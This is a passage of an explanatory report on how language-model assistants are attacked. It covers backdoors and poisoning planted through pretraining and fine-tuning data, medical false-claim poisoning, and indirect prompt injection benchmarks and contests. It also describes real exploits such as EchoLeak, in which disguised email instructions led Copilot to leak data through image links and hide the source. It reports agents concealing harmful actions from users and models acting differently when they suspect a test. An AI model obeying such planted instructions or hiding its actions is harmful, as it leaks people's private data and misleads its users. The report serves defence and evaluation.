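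*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) directly tested whether backdoors survive post-training. The researchers trained three models from scratch on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoors survived, which is evidence that a pretraining backdoor can persist into an agent with tools. However, the largest model had 4 billion parameters, fewer than a third as many as the largest in the 250-document study.

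An attacker would also have to reach far more than 250 pages, because developers discard most web text before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would get through:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

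P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But they planted nothing on live sites, and some sites that look open may block automated posts. They also tested only one developer's published filters.

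Their comparison with the 250-document result is also imprecise, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At those lengths, 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text, and neither study tested whether that would be enough. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

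Graf and colleagues measured how models were affected by planted training text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. The poisoned tokens numbered about 520,000, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Most of the effect was gone after ordinary instruction training on clean examples, when the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%.

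This finding is compatible with the survival of backdoors in the agents, because the faults were of different kinds. Clean post-training examples rarely contain a backdoor's secret trigger, so they do little to remove the behavior it sets off. A general preference for Boeing can show up in any conversation about aircraft, so ordinary training may correct it.

### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of false medical claims in training data in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. A summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), describes the study as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and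 medication, and the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing false material and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies made more false claims about the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The researchers then reduced the false material to 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot gives no rate for an unpoisoned model, so the figure doesn't show how much the poisoning added. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant.

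The team estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the number of articles must grow with the training data. Souly's experiment undermines that assumption for backdoors, but it may still hold for medical facts, because a false claim about a common drug competes with a great deal of accurate writing about it, while a trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text.

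The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five of the standard medical tests that the team used, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning. Neither changing the prompt nor further instruction training corrected the errors, which is worse than the results from Graf's models would suggest.

The team proposed checking each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. Software extracts the medical terms from an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which would also matter in a busy clinic. Since the check looks only at the answer, it should work whether an error came from training or from a retrieved document. Outsiders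 often can't tell which, as with bixonimania, an invented disease that chatbots described as real.

### Fine-tuning on an institution's own records

A hospital that buys a commercial model cannot control its pretraining, only the fine-tuning the hospital does itself. *SCOUT* (2025) notes that medical institutions often fine-tune smaller models on their own premises to keep control of patient records. Fine-tuning on site gives a different group of people access to the training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare models, describes insiders as the most serious practical risk at this stage because they work directly with the hospital's training process.

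Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, measured how far poisoned fine-tuning could change medical advice. They took real, publicly available hospital notes and generated both normal and harmful responses to them. They then fine-tuned several models on one kind or the other. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

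| Share of cases in which the model recommended | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| An MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Exam scores again did little to reveal the poisoning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for the clean version. The poisoned versions of the open model Llama 3.3 had unusually large parameter changes, which might help an institution detect poisoning if it can inspect its own model.

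However, the attack needed a lot of poisoned data. Its effect grew with the poisoned share of the training set, and for some kinds of scan it levelled off only when about 75% of the set was poisoned. The models tested on exams had been fine-tuned only on poisoned answers. A contractor who prepares the whole training set could carry out such an attack, but not a clerk who slips a few false records into a hospital's files.

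Narrower faults require far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a training set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90% with the trigger and near zero without it.

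*PoisonForge* (2026) used only ten poisoned examples to make models insert a chosen kind of detail, such as a year or a place, into their answers on one task. The ten examples for years contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average. Software that searched the answers for those seven years would have missed most of the altered answers.

An institution might try to protect itself by testing each batch of data before adding it to the rest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which this would fail. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name to the training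 data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained on those lists alone can't learn that the name is what matters. The clean lists supply the contrast. The effect was smaller for a more worrying fault. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction, and left it unchanged under a normal one. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data closely. A hospital could well meet that condition if it mixes a supplier's records with its own in the same format.

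### Known cases

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and the only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. None of the later studies described here identifies a company, hospital, court, university or public body whose assistant an attacker has compromised through its training data.

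This is less reassuring than it would be for poisoned documents, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and the medical experiments suggest that a model can give harmful advice and still pass its tests. Even so, an attacker who wants to mislead a particular institution this year has quicker methods than waiting for a developer to collect a page and train on it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, describes indirect prompt injection as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for deployed assistants that retrieve documents or act as agents.

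## Staged attacks on test assistants: competitions and developers' own tests

An instruction planted in an email can work the first time an assistant reads it, so researchers can test indirect prompt injection much faster than they can test poisoned training data. They set up a mock workplace, such as an inbox of invented messages, and give an assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising the latest mail. One message contains the attacker's instruction, for example to send a file to an outside address. Software then checks whether the assistant called its mail tool with that address, which lets researchers score hundreds of thousands of attempts.

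Attack success rates in these tests range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and what the researchers counted as a try.

### A contest on a mock inbox

The largest public collection of such attacks written by people comes from a contest that Microsoft researchers helped to organise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send a particular message to an outside address. The assistant ran on one of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, behind various defences. The participants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's reply.

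In the two easier levels, the planted email was always among those the assistant read. In the two harder ones, a retriever had to pick it from the mailbox as one of the ten emails most relevant to the user's question. At the hardest level, the assistant also had to copy a profit forecast from another email into the message it sent.

The first phase of the contest produced these results:

| Stage | Emails left |
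|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Reached the model's context | 362,000 |
| Escaped the detectors | 180,000 |
| Assistant called the mail tool | 7,200 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 |
| Address and content were correct | 3,000 |

Complete attacks therefore made up about 0.8% of submissions. Another 21,400 emails produced exactly the right message, but a detector had flagged them. Without the detectors, about 6.6% of submissions would have worked, and participants might have done even better because they would not have needed to disguise their emails.

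The 0.8% also understates a determined attacker's chances, because each failed draft counts as a separate attempt. Of the teams that tried the hardest level against GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually got past a text classifier, 32% got past a second language model that judged the emails, and 17% got past all the defences together. Successful teams averaged 89 submissions before first beating the classifier and 506 before first beating the judging model.

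Many of the successful emails contained no obvious command. One reads like a note from a harried colleague asking for a favour, and such notes are common in real inboxes.

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from it on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. These rates are much higher than 0.8% partly because the replay counted any unauthorised use of the mail tool, had no detector to get past, and presumably used emails that had already worked at least once. Still, the contest's attacks were clearly much harder for GPT-5 to resist than those in earlier tests of agents, most of which rely on a few fixed templates. Attacks in those tests succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time.

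### New attacks and familiar ones

In a government test, an attack written for a specific model succeeded far more often than existing attacks. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source set of mock workplaces, to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks were written for one of AgentDojo's mock workplaces but also worked in the other three.

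Both measurements used the same model, so its 11% had reflected the age of the attacks more than the model's resistance. A developer can train a model to ignore well-known attacks, and a test that uses only those attacks will then give a reassuring score.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, a model that anyone can download. Reflection tested Beam and several rivals in two mock workplaces, using one fixed message written to look as if it came from the user. It warns that the results cover only this attack and don't show how well the models resist attackers who adapt.

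The other figures come from *FrontierBreach* by PromptArmor, which sells security services to companies that use AI. PromptArmor took long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from an existing benchmark and added attacks generalised from ones its own researchers had found. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and altering systems.

| Model | Reflection's two tests, one fixed attack | PromptArmor's test |
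|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1%, 3.6% | 72.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1%, 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0%, 0.2% | 31.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6%, 0.4% | 30.5% |

The tasks and the software around the models differed too, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the near-zero figures in the middle column don't show that these models are safe to use in a hospital.

The FrontierBreach figures need caution for a different reason. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high success rates, chose the attacks itself and advertises the benchmark as the one with the highest success against leading models. Even so, the best models resisted most of the attacks, which succeeded 2.4% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal 91.4% of the time.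 The margins of error are between two and seven percentage points, so the order of the first few models could easily change in another run, but chance could not explain the gap between them and Grok 4.5.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack anonymised models for prize money. It kept 4,700 successful attacks from the first of the two contests with published results as a benchmark covering 44 mock settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most of the 19 models tested broke their operators' rules in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 attempts. Claude models later became so resistant to these attacks that their scores on the benchmark barely differed. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic has replaced it with a newer one.

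The second contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks whether there are any urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

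Of all the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. General capability explained little of the difference. Attacks succeeded at quite different rates against models with similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more.

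The results look rather different when grouped by scenario. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An institution that uses an agent for one fixed task might care more about these figures, because an attacker needs only one text that works on that task.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger emailing a real company knows neither, so their attempt would probably succeed less often.

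However, a skilled attacker could exceed these rates, which are averages over all participants and include abandoned drafts. Participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A few participants also strongly influenced the results. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to attack. Kimi K2, the only model the team later tested both ways, resisted attacks somewhat better with reasoning.

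An attacker may not need to know which model an institution uses, because attacks that work on the most resistant model often work on others. When the team re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the scenarios and on nine models.

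CAISI, which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that organisations could use such contests to compare the models they might adopt. That seems a better use of the results than estimating the probability that an attack will succeed, because the ranking of the models stayed largely stable during the contest, while the absolute rates depended on who took part and how they worked. But the ranking goes out of date. When attacks were re-run, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by late 2026 the Gemini 4 models were at the top of PromptArmor's list.

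### An automated attacker

Contests are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so Gray Swan also built an AI attacker called Shade. The company trained Shade on many attack strategies, including some from its contests. Shade writes an attack, reads the target's response and tries again, up to 200 times per scenario.

Before releasing Beam, Reflection commissioned a Shade test of it. For the part on indirect injection, Gray Swan collected 85 recorded work sessions from coding agents and personal assistants. In each session, it picked a place where an outsider could realistically put text and a harmful goal that the agent could accomplish in one turn. Gray Swan then replayed the session from that place with Shade's text inserted and Beam in control.

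Besides the success rate per attempt, Reflection reports a break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. In most areas of the Shade test, including indirect injection, single attempts on Beam rarely worked, but the persistent search succeeded at least once in most scenarios. The success rate per attempt suits an institution that expects an occasional crude attempt, while the break rate is more relevant if it expects a patient attacker who can see what happens.

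The recorded sessions make this test more realistic than one that uses an invented inbox, but they make it harder to compare models. Beam had to continue work that another model had begun, and a model may behave unexpectedly when it does this.

The other difficulty is that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models, so Shade may miss weaknesses that only Beam has and make Beam look safer than it is. But the attacks that beat Claude in the contest worked very well on other models. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and Reflection advises caution when comparing models.

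### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An assistant that resists 99% of planted emails on average could still have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of obeying at least one if it reads a hundred of them.

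In practice the attempts are not independent, as developers' own figures show. Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of new models, give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the rates for that model in a test by Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, and TechFeed reports them for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. CAISI also repeated five of its attacks 25 times each. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

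| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
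| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every row. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of them can't be broken at all, and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken about 43% of them instead of 63%, because further attempts don't help on the scenarios that can't be broken.

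Other dependencies matter more in a real institution. An attacker who gets feedback can improve the text after each failure, making later attempts more likely to succeed, but an administrator who notices the first suspicious email can stop later ones by blocking the sender. If 500 members of staff ask about leave and the assistant retrieves the same poisoned guide each time, the attacker gets 500 attempts from one planted document. Because those attempts are so similar, they may succeed for a large share of the staff or for almost none.

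Attack success rates also vary a good deal between uses of the same model. Without added safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the system card, that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios where the model controlled a web browser. This is a real advance, but "solved" is too strong, because zero breaks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios being breakable. Anthropic also ran the model inside its own software, so an institution that builds its own agent on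 Opus 5 may not get the same protection.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of its recent models. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, there were signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a real choice. The audits covered behaviour in general, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed it. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, injection tests will understate how often attacks succeed.

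### Injected medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports one of the highest attack success rates. The study uses 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. In one, a pregnant woman asks for help with nausea, and the attacker wants the chatbot to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Some of the injected instructions included invented clinical guidelines or summaries of nonexistent research.

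The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, with and without the injection. The models gave the harmful recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in four of the 108 ordinary ones. Haiku resisted the injection in six dialogues, including all three about thalidomide. In 69.4% of the injected dialogues, the models maintained the harmful recommendation after the patient asked whether it was safe.

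A small follow-up ran the thalidomide scenario on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four.

Yet the 94.4% figure is weak evidence about planted documents, because the researchers' software inserted the instructions into the patient's own message, and the models received them as if the patient had written them. Developers train models to follow users much more readily than web pages or files. A real attacker would need to control something between the patient and the chatbot, for example through a malicious browser extension. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injections require no privileged access, which is true of many attacks but hardly of this one. An attacker with that much control could probably rewrite the chatbot's answer on the patient's screen without involving the model.

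The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 108 injected dialogues cover only 36 combinations of model and scenario. The study does show that these models would recommend a notoriously dangerous drug when false evidence for it appeared in the conversation. That is a concern for any hospital whose assistant retrieves outside documents, although nobody in this study planted a document for an assistant to retrieve.

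### Permissions, monitoring and staff

Almost all these tests measure whether a model complies once it has read the attacker's text, which is the middle factor in the earlier formula for harm. The LLMail-Inject contest also covered part of the first factor, because in the harder levels a retriever had to select the planted email. But the participants knew what the user would ask about, while an outsider who writes to a real organisation usually has to guess.

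The tests leave out most of the protections an institution puts around its assistant. Suppose the supplier's benefits guide at the university contains an instruction to send staff records to an outside address. If the assistant can send mail only within the university, the attack fails even when the model obeys. If a member of staff has to approve each message, they may notice the strange address. A log of outgoing mail won't stop the first leak but may help prevent another. A test's success rate would be the same for a university with all three protections and one with none.

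An average success rate also mixes serious and trivial actions. The five attacks that CAISI repeated ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The data theft succeeded much less often than the average of 57%, but running a malicious program, which can lead to a full cyberattack, succeeded often. An institution, whichever model it uses, could remove much of that risk by not letting the assistant run programs it has downloaded.

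Staff may be less able to catch these attacks than they seem. In most scenarios of Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it, so an employee who read only that reply would have seen an ordinary summary. The evidence would have been in the record of the agent's actions, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

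## Researchers' demonstrations against workplace products

Security researchers also attack finished products with the vendor's filters in place, and usually report their findings to the vendor before publishing. In these proofs of concept, the researchers play both the attacker and the victim. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public on 11 June 2025.

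### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Labs, the research team at the startup Aim Security, found the Microsoft Copilot flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the team took about three months to work out how Copilot operated. The attacker in their scenario is an outsider who can't log in to Copilot or open any of the organisation's files. They only have to send one email, from any address, to an employee who uses Copilot.

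*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, describes how the researchers got past a Microsoft classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. They wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot. A similar disguise also worked in the LLMail-Inject contest.

The researchers wrote a long email covering several common office topics, such as leave and onboarding, so that its passages would match more questions. They had to guess how the retriever worked because Microsoft doesn't publish the details. The email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often.

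Once the email was in the context, its instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information there into the web address of an image. A browser loads the images in an answer automatically, so displaying the answer sent the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft guarded against this with a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and a rule that let the browser load images only from approved sites. The researchers wrote the link in a form the filter missed and sent the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instructions came from.

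Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning the mailbox in the background and acting on the email by itself, but in Ravia's account and in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, Copilot reads the email only when a question leads it there. This makes any single email less certain to work, but it offers little protection to an employee who uses Copilot every day, because the email can stay in the mailbox for weeks.

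The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context. According to Ravia, this included the whole conversation, any mail, files or chats that Copilot had fetched, and background details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The information exposed would therefore depend on who asked the question and what it was about. The context might include an email to her manager about her pregnancy if the lecturer in the university example asked about her leave, or a colleague's file if a personnel officer asked about a disciplinary case.

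### Severity, repair and affected customers

Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, rated it 7.5, or high. Neither score measures how often the attack works. According to the record at GCVE (2025), another public database, both organisations gave the flaw 3.9 for ease of attack, since it required no login and, in their assessment, no action by the user. Microsoft scored the impact at 4.7 and NIST at 3.6, because Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker might also alter some data.

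Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, discovered further problems in May and, according to Reddy and Gujral, deployed the final repair on its own servers that month. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for Microsoft to take to fix a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Customers didn't have to install anything, but as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack before the fix.

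A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to fix the flaw "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's notice, nobody had exploited the flaw. In a record dated 14 June 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation, and Aim knew of no affected customers. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but it didn't explain in its statement to Goldman what it had checked, and an employee would have seen little more than a broken image. The statements are good evidence that nobody used EchoLeak on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody ever used it.

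Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, though the only known theft took place in the researchers' own test. Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on Ravia's report on his own blog, had already seen the same general method used against a dozen products. He suggests that in most of those attacks the victim had to click a link.

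### Later flaws in Copilot and Rovo

Microsoft's repair closed the routes that Aim had found, but other researchers found new ones. *SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing a prompt, which Copilot carried out as if the victim had typed it. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email, which can contain a login code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard against such images took effect only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image.

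Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 in its notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The company reported no exploitation and said customers needed to take no action. The score is one point lower than NIST's score for EchoLeak, and the two assessments differ only in that SearchLeak required a click.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published in August, describes flaws in Copilot Personal, a consumer product separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft (2026) lists the affected product as "Copilot Web". The flaws still matter to employers whose staff connect a work mailbox or calendar to the consumer version, because one click could make Copilot search those accounts and send what it found to an outside server. In a separate test, the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, which planted a false entry in Copilot's memory. The entry stayed until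 the user deleted it. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers another set of flaws, since patched, in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version.

Two security companies separately attacked Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Rovo works across Jira, which organisations use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise Jira tickets. Rovo searches both products, adds what it finds to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address. If the user returns to the chat later, they see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the leak.

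The attack in Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), like SearchLeak, started with a link. According to The Hacker News (2026), Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward for the report. PromptArmor reported another flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and followed up twice. When PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August, Atlassian had sent it only a case number and thanks. The Hacker News checked three days later and could not confirm a fix.

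In a statement to SecurityWeek for *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Atlassian compared the problem to phishing, said that a user must first give Rovo untrusted content, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. This advice is hard to follow because people can't see hidden instructions, and some of the content in Atlassian's products comes from strangers by design. Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes an earlier demonstration in which an outsider put instructions in a customer-support ticket. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool carried out the instructions with the employee's access rights.

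| Published | Product and finder | Entry point | Data the attack could reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), Ravia | An email from anyone | Anything in Copilot's context | Fixed in May 2025; no customers affected, according to Microsoft |
| June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise (SearchLeak), Varonis | A clicked link | The user's mail, calendar and work files | Fixed; no exploitation, according to Microsoft |
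| August 2026 | Atlassian Rovo, PromptArmor | An uploaded file | Jira tickets, Confluence documents and connected services | No confirmed fix as of 8 August; advice to check sources, in SecurityWeek |
| August 2026 | Atlassian Rovo (RovoBlast), Varonis | A clicked link | Jira, Confluence and connected services such as SharePoint | Fixed on 8 July 2026, according to The Hacker News |
| August 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Personal (CoSnitch), Varonis | A clicked link; a web page for the false memory | Connected mail, files and calendar | Fixed on 18 August 2026; notice from Microsoft |

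EchoLeak and PromptArmor's attack on Rovo are indirect prompt injections. In the link attacks, by contrast, the product presents the attacker's words to the model as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust documents does little against them. The link attacks are therefore better evidence of how the vendor built the product than of how easily its model is fooled.

### A two-cent bank transfer

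Anyone who knows a bank customer's account number can send that customer money with a short description attached, which gives attackers an unusual entry point. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the security company Blue41, tested what an attacker could do with this entry point in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Bunq is a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers by Blue41's count, and its app includes an assistant that answers questions about the customer's account.

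The researchers transferred €0.02 to a test target and wrote instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the payment records, including the new one, and passed them to its model. The model followed the instructions and showed the customer a message, falsely presented as coming from the bank, that asked them to confirm their identity. Such a message can mention the customer's real payments, and it appears inside the bank's app, where people have little reason to suspect fraud.

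Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection could catch a crude attempt, but the researchers' text resembled ordinary payment data and looked harmless on its own. Blue41 and Bunq discussed several remedies, including withholding payment descriptions from the model when a question doesn't require them. They then checked together that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw.

The demonstration ended with the fake message. The assistant didn't move any money, and a real customer would still have to believe the message and hand something over. But sending the text to a thousand customers would cost only €20, so an attacker could fail many times and keep trying. The public account comes from Blue41, which presents it as an example of its own work, so it has less outside confirmation than EchoLeak.

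### Entry, access rights and exit

These attacks share what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, reads text from unvetted sources, and can send data out. Varonis divides the attacks into three steps, "Enter, Evade, Escape", the second being to get past the filters. In both descriptions, the assistant acts as a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access.

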